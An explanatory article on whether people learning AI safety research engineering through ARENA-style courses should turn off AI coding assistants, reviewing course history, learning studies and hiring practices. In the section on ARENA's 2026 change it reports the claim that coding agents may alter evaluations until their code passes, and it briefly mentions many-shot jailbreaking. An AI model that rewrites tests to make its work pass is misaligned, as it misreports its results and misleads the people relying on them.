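# Whether to turn off AI coding assistants while learning machine-learning safety engineering

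## What do ARENA-style courses teach, and what have they advised about AI assistants since 2022?

Technical AI safety is the field that tries to find and fix dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Much of the work is research engineering, which means building and running the code, data and experiments that empirical AI research needs. People have usually learned it by writing neural networks and experiments from scratch in a structured course. An AI coding assistant is any tool that uses a language model to write, complete, explain or debug code. These tools pose a problem for trainees because they can now complete most of the course exercises.

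Some teachers and learners turn assistants off during exercises because they worry about delegation, which here means having the assistant produce the solution instead of working it out oneself. Others think working with assistants is a core skill of the job that learners should practise from the start. Much of the argument is about one course, ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London whose exercises anyone can also study at home.

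### From MLAB to ARENA

ARENA descends from MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, ran in January and August 2022. *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp*, Redwood's call for applicants to the August round, describes about eight hours a day of pair programming, in which two people work on the same code together, in addition to lectures and readings. Participants would implement many small things from a carefully ordered curriculum rather than read papers or replicate whole ones, because small tasks show a learner much sooner whether an idea has worked. Redwood also cared more that people understood the material deeply than that they finished it.

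ARENA kept the method. In *ARENA 2.0*, the organisers' report on the second cohort, O'Rourke and McDougall write that the summer 2023 curriculum combined MLAB with Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum and feedback from the first ARENA. Participants who had hoped to learn about large-scale training and reinforcement learning from human feedback complained that these parts relied on existing libraries, which hid the details. The organisers' remedy was to have people implement more from scratch. Other bootcamps have since borrowed the material. ARBOx, in Oxford, compresses ARENA into two weeks. ML for Good cites both MLAB and ARENA as inspiration in *ML4G 2.0*, and adds workshops on strategy and governance.

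By 2026 the programme had settled into five weeks:

- an optional week on the fundamentals of neural networks, including backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight should change in training
- transformers (the network design behind current language models) and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes internally
- reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards
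- evaluations of language models, including models that act as agents
- a capstone project

A day runs from ten to six. It opens with a lecture, and most of the rest is pair programming. Teaching assistants walk the room, and participants can call one over on Slack. Each evening, participants rate their pairing, and an algorithm uses the ratings to match people who work well together. In the discussion under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a former participant and teaching assistant estimated that the schedule leaves about five and a half to six and a half working hours a day. The post proposes replacing the exercises with week-long research sprints.

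The exercises come in notebooks that mix explanation with unfinished code. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes how the writer typically replicates a paper first, then designs the exercises while writing the solution functions. The learner gets a documented function to fill in and a test that checks whether it behaves correctly.

Attention, the step in which a transformer lets each token of a text draw on the others, shows what such a task demands. The code turns every token into a query, a key and a value, stacks these into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and computes

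$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of one query. For a text of $n$ tokens, $QK^\top$ is an $n \times n$ table with a score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one. A model that predicts the next token must also blank out every score that points forward in the text. That is one line of algebra, but real code handles several texts and several attention "heads" at once, so the learner has four array dimensions to keep straight and must decide which multiplies which. Getting it wrong a few times is a large part of the exercise.

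An assistant can write the same lines from the function's name and description. These tasks are good for teaching because they are small, have one right answer, and come with a test that confirms it. The same features make them close to ideal for a language model, and ARENA's public solutions were probably in its training data too.

### Three kinds of assistant

"Using AI" on such an exercise can mean different things. One is inline completion, where the editor suggests code unprompted as the learner types. After the first line of a function, a plausible body appears in grey, and the learner can accept it with one keystroke. GitHub Copilot made this familiar. GitHub previewed the tool in 2021 and opened it to all individual developers in June 2022.

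Chat assistants are language models that the user questions in a separate window or sidebar. They quickly became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The learner has to ask a question, and can ask for an explanation or a hint as easily as for the answer.

A coding agent plans, edits files, runs code and fixes errors with little step-by-step direction. Given an ARENA notebook, it can fill in every function, run the tests and keep going until they pass. Early agents were clumsy. Cognition announced one called Devin in March 2024, and Hughes and Perez found it promising but not yet seamless in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, a guide from around the start of 2025. Devin had got stuck checking code style with the wrong version of Python, and it cost $500 a month. Anthropic previewed its agent Claude Code in February 2025, and during that year agents became everyday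 tools for many programmers.

### The advice from 2022 to 2025

Redwood's call for applications to the second MLAB contains no rule about AI assistants. This is weak evidence of Redwood's views on them, because applications closed on 27 May 2022, a few weeks before Copilot became generally available.

The earliest sign of ARENA's own view on AI assistants is favorable. In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared and a month after GPT-4 came out, ARENA invited applications for its second cohort. It listed "using GPT-3 and 4 to streamline your learning" among the first week's subjects, along with version control and good coding practice.

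Earlier versions of ARENA also recommended doing the exercises without GitHub Copilot, according to its founder, Callum McDougall, in *New ARENA material*, a post from the last week of February 2026. McDougall explains that things like the exact matrix multiplications in attention are "important to get a gears-level understanding for", meaning an understanding of how something works inside, not just how it behaves. McDougall gives neither the original wording nor a date, and ARENA's announcements and reports contain no dated, written rule against assistants for 2022 to 2025.

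If the advice against Copilot and the session on GPT-4 did overlap, they need not have clashed. Copilot completed code inline, but a learner can ask a chat assistant about attention and still write the function alone. The objection to Copilot cannot simply have been that learners would see the answers. The former teaching assistant who described the timetable recalls that many notebooks hold more than a day's work by design, and that ARENA itself recommended skipping some exercises or looking at the solution when time ran short, though this too is a memory and not a written rule. Learners choose to open a solution, usually after an attempt, whereas inline completion offers the answer before they have had time to try.

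Meanwhile, advice for people doing research had moved the other way, towards using assistants. John Hughes, an independent alignment researcher, and Ethan Perez, who supervises junior researchers in the fellowship programme MATS, wrote their guide partly for newcomers to that programme, a common next step after ARENA. "Code-assisting tools are now considered essential in our research projects", they write. Their top recommendation is the editor Cursor, which by then combined all three kinds of assistant (line completion, a chat panel and an agent) in one window. Their reason is speed. Perez gives "getting ideas to work quickly" 70% of the weight when judging collaborators, and spends about three quarters of the time on fast, disposable experiments. Many-shot jailbreaking, a well-known attack on language models, began as a notebook of about 50 lines.

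Hughes and Perez were writing about how to get an experiment done, while ARENA's older advice to leave Copilot off was about how to come to understand what the experiment does. Their guide therefore doesn't quite overrule that advice, though a newcomer could easily think it does. Still, anyone going from the course to the fellowship would have had to change habits sharply, and the guide makes it hard to argue that research engineers will work without assistants once they have jobs.

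Outside London, assistants also filled gaps in the teaching. In the summer of 2025, a Finnish bootcamp took a dozen people through five weeks of ARENA material remotely. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* reports that the one teacher was online for three or four hours a day, for participants spread from East Asia to the American west coast, and that pair programming happened only a few times. It adds that, "fortunately", language models had become good enough to help people significantly. The organisers also encouraged participants to use the models as a writing aid in a workshop on threat scenarios. A ban on assistants would have harmed these learners more than it would harm someone in London with a partner and a teacher in the room.

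ARENA opened applications for its seventh cohort on 30 September 2025 with the line about "GPT-3 and 4" unchanged, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 the month before. Nobody seems to have revised the line since 2023, so it is weak evidence of what the first week covered.

The same selection round included a coding test that ARENA describes as "Leetcode-style", after a website of short programming puzzles. ARENA does not say there whether applicants may use an AI assistant. If not, ARENA has judged that unaided coding matters, at least for selecting applicants.

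### The change in 2026

McDougall's post of February 2026 is the clearest statement of a change of mind. In it, McDougall announced new exercise sets, most of them on recent alignment research, and ended with a section on why anyone should still work through such material in a "vibe-code world", where people build software by describing it to a model. McDougall writes that some of the old reasoning still holds, but much has changed since the first versions of the course. McDougall would now "generally lean towards" recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster, and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

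ARENA's tools changed along with its advice. Its new course website has a sidebar where learners can select parts of the material and ask a language model about them, or download the selection to give to another model.

This is only a leaning, and it leaves learners to judge which exercises are worthwhile before they have done them, which is hard for a beginner. Learners also still build things by hand in the new material. In one set, they construct attribution graphs (maps of which internal features of a model influence which others) from scratch, including the code that prunes the graph, before they are introduced to the library that does it for them. In another, they write a function that the original demonstration supplied ready-made. McDougall recommends the chapter on building a transformer from scratch as a prerequisite for every new set.

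*New ARENA material* also lists what the course should offer that a research paper and Claude Code would not. The notebooks are tested, so learners don't lose time to broken imports. The exercises are ordered to build understanding and give the context of the wider field. The last item is scepticism. McDougall argues that agents write decent first drafts of code and of the evaluations that check it, but on further iterations may alter the evaluations until the code passes. One exercise therefore gives the learner a failed experiment in steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, and asks them to explain the mechanism behind the failure. An agent could attempt this too, but the learner would still have to know whether to believe its explanation.

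ARENA 8.0, which ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, was the first cohort to use the new chapter in London. Neither its impact report nor the one for ARENA 7.0, which ran in January and February, states a rule on AI assistants. When ARENA asked participants what the curriculum should add, their most frequent requests included agentic coding workflows, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), scalable oversight and more on AI control.

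The same 26 people's average confidence that they could build a toy one-layer transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 out of 10 before the course to 9.2 at the end, when 16 of them chose 10. Their average confidence that they could build an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, rose from 2.9 to 7.6.

These numbers cannot show how assistants affect learning. They record confidence, and nobody was tested on building the transformer without AI assistance. There was also no comparison group. ARENA did not record who used an assistant or for what, so a participant who wrote every line and one who accepted every suggestion could both have honestly answered 9, the second perhaps assuming they would have an assistant. The starting scores are also unreliable because a significant minority said afterwards that they had underestimated themselves in the first survey, which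 would exaggerate the gain.

The report's estimates of self-study time don't clearly show whether assistants have made studying alone quicker. Participants guessed that learning the transformer and interpretability material alone would have taken them 2.4 weeks, down from 3.2 in the previous cohort and 3.5 in the one before. But over the last two cohorts, the estimate for reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 weeks to 3.3, and the one for the fundamentals rose from 1.6 to 2.6. The summer cohort also had more doctoral researchers and fewer software engineers than the winter one, and the interpretability week had new content. In 2023, O’Rourke and McDougall wanted a way to measure learning other than self-reporting, but three years later most of ARENA's evidence still comes from participants' own sense of how they did.

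## Do people learn less when an AI assistant helps them write the code?

The argument for turning assistants off is that people learn to implement things like attention by working out the solution and fixing their own mistakes, so they learn less when an assistant does much of that work.

How much of the work an AI assistant takes over depends on the learner, who may have an agent repair the code or only ask a chat assistant what softmax does. The conclusion that people learn less with an assistant also needs the rarely stated assumption that they don't spend the effort they save on something equally instructive, such as a harder exercise.

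Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of competitive programmers, puts this into a small model:

$$z = L(e, a), \qquad L(0, a) = 0.$$

Here $z$ is the skill a person has without AI, $e$ is the effort they put into practice and $a$ is how much they use AI. The second equation means that no amount of AI produces skill in someone who makes no effort. Yao also assumes that AI makes real effort more productive. If both assumptions hold, one learner can gain skill faster with AI while another gains none, depending on whether access to it lowers $e$.

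An AI assistant could also impair skill formation, which is acquiring a new ability, or cause skill atrophy, which is losing an ability through lack of practice. An epidemiologist who comes to ARENA knowing Python but not transformers could both fail to learn to write attention and get rusty at Python. Most studies of programmers test only skill formation.

### A trial with an unfamiliar library

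The most direct test so far is a randomized trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous code. Asynchronous code lets a program do other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server.

Half of them had a sidebar chat assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete, correct answer if asked. The other half had the instructions and web search. Everyone got up to 35 minutes for two tasks: a timer that kept counting while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Then, without AI, they took a 14-question quiz on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

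The people with the assistant averaged 50% and the people without it 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme the study came out of. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter in relative terms. (The paper itself gives a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points.) The standardized effect was

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{no AI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{AI}}}{s} = 0.738,$$

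where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. With an effect that size, a typical person in the unassisted group would outscore roughly three quarters of the assisted group. The p-value was 0.01, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. But with 26 people on each side the estimate is loose, and the true $d$ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The unassisted group still did better on a quiz about the tasks, even though some of its members hadn't completed them.

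Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic describes the sample as mostly junior. The unassisted group scored higher at every level of experience. This makes the result more relevant to ARENA, whose participants are usually new to the material but not to programming.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, and the screen recordings suggest why. The median person without AI ran into three errors, and the median person with it ran into one. Some errors were typos, which teach little, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, Python warns that a coroutine "was never awaited" when someone calls an asynchronous function without the keyword that makes the program wait for it. To clear that warning, people have to learn what the keyword does, and the quiz tested this kind of knowledge. Shen and Tamkin think people built the skill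 by clearing such errors unaided. That is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because they randomized access to the assistant, not the number of errors.

### Objections to the trial

In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the blogger jenniferplusplus argues that the trial effectively compared having coding tools with having none. Participants worked in a browser-based interview platform that seems to have lacked code completion, so the assistant gave one group help with syntax that any modern editor would provide. In a pilot, people without AI had lost time on string formatting and exception handling.

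This objection is weaker than it looks because Shen and Tamkin added hints on those two points before the main trial, and the quiz didn't ask anyone to write code. Worse tools should also have held the unassisted group back, yet it scored higher. One could reply that the group learned from the extra struggle, but that is an argument for turning assistants off.

Her complaint about time pressure is stronger. The participants were crowdworkers who were paid a flat $150 and told to finish as fast as they could, so they had little reason to care about Trio afterwards. Someone who has taken five weeks off to learn about transformers has more reason to keep thinking while using an assistant, so the loss might be smaller on a course. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a month.

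In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when they hand it to a model, but points out that they may get through more tasks. If they learn three quarters as much from each task, they learn the same amount overall by doing a third more tasks. McDougall's advice to use language models to get through ARENA faster depends on a similar trade-off.

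The people in the trial who handed everything over to the AI learned roughly three quarters as much per hour as the unassisted group. They took 19.5 minutes instead of about 25, so they could have done about 1.3 times as many tasks in the same time, but they scored 39% on the quiz instead of 67%, or 0.58 times as much. Multiplying 1.3 by 0.58 gives about 0.75. This estimate is crude, since quiz marks aren't units of learning, and a current agent would finish the tasks much faster.

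Goedecke also wonders why the trial used a model as old as GPT-4o. The choice may matter for speed but probably doesn't for learning, because GPT-4o could already do both tasks on its own, and a better model could only have made delegating them smoother.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Individual results varied widely around the 50% average. Shen and Tamkin used the recordings to sort 24 of the 26 people who had the assistant into six patterns.

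| Pattern | What people did | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative AI debugging | Kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
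| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The bottom three patterns in the table cover half of the assisted group. Weighted by size, they average about 69%, slightly above the people who had no assistant, so this half seems to have learned no less by using one. The top three patterns average about 33% on the same weighting.

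These patterns don't establish which ways of using an assistant help people learn. The groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Shen and Tamkin also defined the patterns after the experiment, and participants chose how to use the assistant. People who already understood asynchronous code may have asked better questions and would have done well on the quiz anyway. Anthropic makes no causal claim about the patterns.

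Still, neither spending more time nor typing out the code was enough to help people learn. The people who kept asking the assistant to debug spent the longest on the task and scored the lowest. Nine people pasted in the assistant's code and nine copied it out by hand, and their scores were about the same, so requiring learners to retype whatever the model writes would probably achieve little.

Yao describes a longer experiment with a similar result, a three-month trial by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which patent lawyers drafted with or without AI and later did a task without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them did either badly or well. The average effect of an assistant may therefore not be very useful for predicting how it will affect any one learner.

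### When an agent writes the code

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to harm learning more than their sidebar did, because an agent doesn't require the user to write a careful question. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) have since tested something close to this in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. One group had an agent that edited their files. The other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

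The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but then did much worse on questions about the code they had just submitted ($d$ above 0.8). The questions covered which functions were in the code, what a given piece was for, and what would happen if someone changed it.

Next, everyone had to add features using only the restricted chatbot. The students who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

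Balepur and colleagues tested whether people understood their own program, not whether they learned a skill they could use on the next one. Their comparison group also had AI, so the study isn't a replication of the Trio trial. But because participants were randomly assigned, it does show that the agent caused the drop in understanding, at least for students on a task of under an hour.

Reviewing the agent's work didn't fully make up for this. Students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next prompt. The students who reviewed more carefully also knew more web programming to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

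Students with stronger backgrounds wrote more accurate code among the chatbot users, but among the agent users, strong and weak students submitted equally accurate code, even though the weak ones understood less of it. This is a problem for courses that use automatic tests, such as ARENA, because a teaching assistant can learn almost nothing about an agent user's understanding from passing tests.

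### Contests and courses

Trials lasting an hour can't show what happens over months of practice. Three larger studies cover longer periods, but with less control over who used AI and how.

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for likely signs of it in practice submissions: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries after a failure. Among users who had not reached the finals of two major contests that ban AI, those whose practice showed these signs one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, compared with an average gain of about 300. There was no clear relationship among users who had reached those finals.

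In one of the contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores among people who had started since Copilot appeared. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI and eliminate people who rely on it to do their practice for them. That explanation fits the model, but the result rests on 67 contestants and narrowly misses statistical significance on its own.

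None of this shows that AI caused the differences. The change in practice habits didn't clearly start with the release of either Copilot or ChatGPT, and it was largest on hard problems, where AI should have helped least. An 18-point shortfall on a gain of 300 is also small. If heavy AI use were seriously harming most people's learning, the shortfall would probably be larger, although a noisy measure of AI use could hide a larger effect.

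*Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein et al., 2026) compared students on a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon over ten semesters, half before ChatGPT and half after. Students attempted the same programming task in all 721 enrolments studied. After ChatGPT, they submitted longer programs, and the amount of code they changed between submissions grew to three or four times its earlier level. Scores on individual projects fell slightly, while team project scores rose.

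Zhang and colleagues suspect that students were pasting in AI-written code, which the course banned for individual work. They may be right, but nobody observed it, and students could also have copied solutions from earlier year groups because the task hadn't changed. Students who made bigger edits had slightly lower project scores, but that was already true before ChatGPT. The study is good evidence that students code differently now, but weak evidence that they learn less.

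*The GPT Surprise*, by Nie, Chandak and colleagues, reports a randomized Stanford trial with 5,831 active students on a free online course for beginners. The researchers offered 60% of the students a GPT-4 chat, with prompts designed to keep it from giving them solutions. About 44% of the students with access took the optional exam, compared with 48% of the rest, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Students with access also did less homework.

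Students were chosen at random to receive the offer, so the offer caused the drop. Using the chat probably wasn't the main cause, if it was a cause at all. Only 14.2% of those with access ever opened it, and 62% of these users took the exam. They could account for the whole drop only if more than 90% of them would have taken the exam without the offer. It seems more likely that the email announcing the tool, which described both its benefits and its risks, discouraged some students.

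Nie and colleagues estimate that students who used the chat scored 6.8 percentage points higher than they would have without it. This figure is less certain than the one for participation because students chose whether to use the chat and whether to sit the exam, and the estimate relies on statistical adjustment for both choices. It is still consistent with the results for the better half of the Trio group, and with a trial in school mathematics where a tutor limited to hints avoided the losses that plain ChatGPT caused.

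### Losing a skill one already had

The best-known evidence of skill atrophy comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of it. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), looked at 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it in the three months after.

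This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period. Doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

A later study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors found them in 31.9% before, 36.3% after and 39.5% while using the AI, but their gain from before to after almost disappeared once the results were adjusted for differences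 between patients. The AI improved their results while they used it, but they didn't clearly learn from it. With only 13 doctors, the study could have missed a modest decline.

Spotting polyps is very different from writing code, and none of the programming studies above tested people on a skill they already had and then retested them after months with an assistant. Yao's study comes closest. Users who joined Codeforces contests between 2015 and 2018 had learned without AI, and among them AI-style practice after ChatGPT's release showed no clear link to slower rating gains. The link was strongest among people who started after Copilot appeared. This hints that assistants are a bigger danger to learning new skills than to keeping existing ones. But the contests were unsupervised and some entrants may have used AI, so the ratings are a poor measure of unaided skill. The case for turning assistants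 off on a course like ARENA should rest on how they affect learning new skills, where the evidence is better.

### How many people a course would need

ARENA's participants rate their own confidence, which can't settle any of this. Suppose the course instead split a cohort at random, let half use assistants, and gave everyone an unaided test. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the Trio trial, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

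$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.738^2} \approx 28.8$$

people. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. That makes 29 per group, or 58 in all, and a correction for small samples raises it to about 30 per group. ARENA 8.0 had 26 participants in total. With 13 on each side, the trial would miss an effect of this size more often than not, and could reliably detect only a $d$ of about 1.1 or more.

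The trial would probably need more than 29 people per group. Small trials that reach significance tend to overestimate effects, and if the true effect were half as large, each group would need about 115 people. Learners may also ignore the rule against using AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, about a quarter of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings. If those people learned as little as the assisted group, the measured effect would shrink by a quarter and each group would need 52 people. Two people programming together also share whatever assistant is open, so ARENA would have to assign pairs instead of individuals, and 26 people make only 13 pairs.

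## Is working with AI assistants now a core skill that the course itself should teach?

Leaving assistants on might still be worthwhile even if students learn less from each exercise. The argument is that safety researchers now do their work through assistants, that doing this well takes practice, and that course exercises are a good place to practise. It works only if all three claims are true, and the claim about exercises is the weakest.

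### What the job involves and what employers test

Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's securities filing. Anthropic's engineers each added more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Europa Press reported in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) that the company also expects a drastic acceleration soon. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that, by another of the company's measures, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development.

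None of these figures singles out safety researchers, and the amount of code is little evidence of who decided what to build. The most direct statement about safety work is still from Hughes and Perez, who wrote almost two years ago that their projects treat such tools as essential. Researchers have probably not gone back to writing all their code by hand since then.

Hiring is more mixed. Anthropic wrote in *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) that it wants candidates who "excel at collaborating with AI", but it asks them to do take-home tests without Claude unless told otherwise, and by default it allows no AI in live interviews. The company had previously barred AI from the whole application process, Fortune (2025) reported. MATS similarly bars applicants to its winter 2027 round from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular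 test or form permits it (*Frequently asked questions*).

Some tests do allow AI assistants. In the autumn 2026 round, MATS gave applicants for empirical research a coding test with a built-in AI copilot and asked them to write evaluations of a language model's outputs. At least one MATS mentor has set a research task of about 12 hours and strongly recommended using language models, to see how people do research with the tools they would actually use.

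The best-documented example comes from performance engineering rather than safety research. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a take-home test in which Anthropic job candidates speed up code for a simulated chip, using AI as they would on the job. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by giving the whole test to Claude Code. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all the candidates, and after Hume redesigned the test, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score within the two-hour limit.

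Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume refused, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people at Anthropic still do vital work with AI at hand, so they should have a way to show their ability while using it. The replacement test uses puzzles in a tiny, unusual instruction set and provides no debugging tools. Candidates can add print statements or have a model build them a debugger, and the test partly measures how they choose. Hume regrets that the test no longer looks much like the job.

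MATS has also had doubts about its conventional coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers three cohorts that took the same standard test from the company CodeSignal. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among the 57 to 71 fellows per cohort with both a score and a mentor's rating, the rank correlation between the two was close to zero (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). In an overview of its admissions data, MATS (2026) recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

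That may be the right decision for MATS, but it doesn't show that coding ability is useless. Mentors rated only people who were admitted, and the test had probably helped select them. Someone admitted with a low score presumably had other strengths, which alone could hide a real link between coding ability and performance.

So a person leaving ARENA has to be ready both for hiring tests that forbid AI agents and for tests that allow them. Someone who can code only with an agent would struggle with Anthropic's default take-home, which forbids them, and someone who has never used one would be at a disadvantage where they are allowed. Employers' practices are a reason to learn to use assistants at some point, but not to keep them on all the time.

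### What there is to practise

Working with an assistant involves specifying the task, designing tests, checking the output and noticing when a result looks wrong. Suppose a learner asks an assistant for the attention step of a language model, and the assistant leaves out the mask that hides later tokens. The code runs, and its output has the right shape. Training seems to go very well, because the model has access to the token it is meant to predict.

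Someone who understands attention would distrust a loss that low. They could confirm the suspicion by changing one token and checking that the outputs at all earlier positions stay the same. In symbols,

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = 0 \quad \text{whenever } j > i,$$

where $x_j$ is the input at position $j$ and $o_i$ is the output at position $i$. A current agent will rarely forget the mask in something this standard. But a lot of research code isn't standard, and a person who can't say what ought to stay unchanged will struggle to write the test.

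Developers elsewhere describe the same kind of work. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked software developers at Microsoft whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 45% described familiar work done faster and 37% described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort. Another 12% described new work that exists because of AI, such as directing agents, building for them and deciding when their output is good enough. One developer complained that AI "sort of just stops", leaving the developer to define what finished means. Another expected most of engineering to involve refining the criteria for success more than the code that meets them.

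Only 2.7% of the answers mentioned setting such standards. The question was open-ended, so many other respondents may set them without thinking to mention it.

The survey can't show whether people get better at directing AI agents with practice. Choudhuri and colleagues collected self-reports at a single point in time, from the 9% of invited developers who replied, and did not measure how well anyone directed an agent or whether they improved. Practice probably helps, since it helps with most skills, but that is a general expectation and not a finding from a study.

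Students may also struggle to learn to use AI assistants well from experience alone. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a trial by Becker and others in which developers working in their own repositories took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown probably no longer holds. The misjudgment is more worrying, because people who can't tell whether an assistant helped will have trouble learning when to use one.

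Knowledge of a particular tool also goes out of date quickly. Coding agents went from clumsy to commonplace within 2025. Hume's redesigned test lasted several months before the next model could pass it. A course on which tasks to trust an agent with would have needed rewriting about as often. Knowing how to specify a task or design a test should stay useful for longer, but researchers needed these skills before assistants existed, and a course can teach much of them without one.

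A harder problem with starting early is that checking code takes an understanding of the subject, which delegation may prevent people from acquiring. In the Trio trial, the people who had an assistant fell furthest behind on the debugging questions, and debugging is the skill someone supervising an agent needs most. One Microsoft developer called domain knowledge "the bulwark against fabrications" and worried about missing more errors as it went stale. Choudhuri and colleagues use "hollow orchestrator" for a developer who approves work they can no longer follow. A beginner who delegates from the first day could end up in the same position without ever having had the skill.

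### Notebooks or research sprints

Even if working with assistants takes practice, an ARENA notebook is a poor place to get it, because the notebook already provides the specification and the test, which leaves the learner little to do except ask the assistant for the code.

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* starts from a similar complaint. Its author, by then a research manager at MATS, argues that safety research consists of self-directed coding with language models, setting up infrastructure and deciding which experiment to run, whereas small exercises with supplied tests remove the uncertainty and the decisions. The author adds that the notebooks also teach little ordinary machine-learning practice, such as tuning hyperparameters, cleaning data or choosing hardware.

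The alternative begins with an optional "Week Zero" on tools and working habits. Participants would learn to estimate how much computing power an experiment needs, to code with assistants such as Claude Code, and to run code in an isolated container where it can't damage anything else. They might also spend a day or two working through advice by Hughes and Perez. Four one-week research sprints would follow, on interpretability, evaluations, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and a topic of the participant's choice. Instead of the last sprint, participants could contribute to open-source software alongside its maintainers, partly to develop taste in code now that models write so much of it. Current MATS fellows would act as mentors.

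A former participant who had since completed MATS supported the idea in the comments. They thought that most of the really valuable material would fit into a week and that solving the exercises had not noticeably improved their research. They wrote that with agentic coding, many of the fine details in the notebooks can be "relatively safely abstracted away".

The comment is useful testimony, but it doesn't support letting an agent write one's first transformer. The commenter had already done the exercises, and people who know how attention works may find it hard to judge how they would manage without that knowledge. The commenter also rated the material on how transformers work as significantly more important than most of the rest, and agreed that the underlying knowledge matters, but expected people to pick it up through research.

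James Hindmarch of ARENA liked the sprints as a separate programme but not as a replacement. Hindmarch thought that beginners would need more help from teaching assistants on open-ended research than on notebooks, and that the field already has many research programmes but relatively few that build skills. James Lester, who has worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx in Oxford, broadly agreed and saw sprints as a next step after structured teaching. ARBOx participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 to the statement that the course had helped them develop technical skills, but this is another self-report, and Lester warned that these can mislead. Another commenter predicted that people would arrive rusty and need closely specified projects of 20 to 30 hours, which would bring back much of the structure that the proposal removes.

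Hindmarch expected four weeks of sprints to do more for people than the current course if everyone arrived already knowing the ARENA material. The proposal would require applicants to show that knowledge by passing an automated quiz, perhaps 30 questions on four notebooks with a pass mark of 80%. The remaining disagreement is about whether enough people would get through the notebooks on their own, which Hindmarch said they generally struggle to do.

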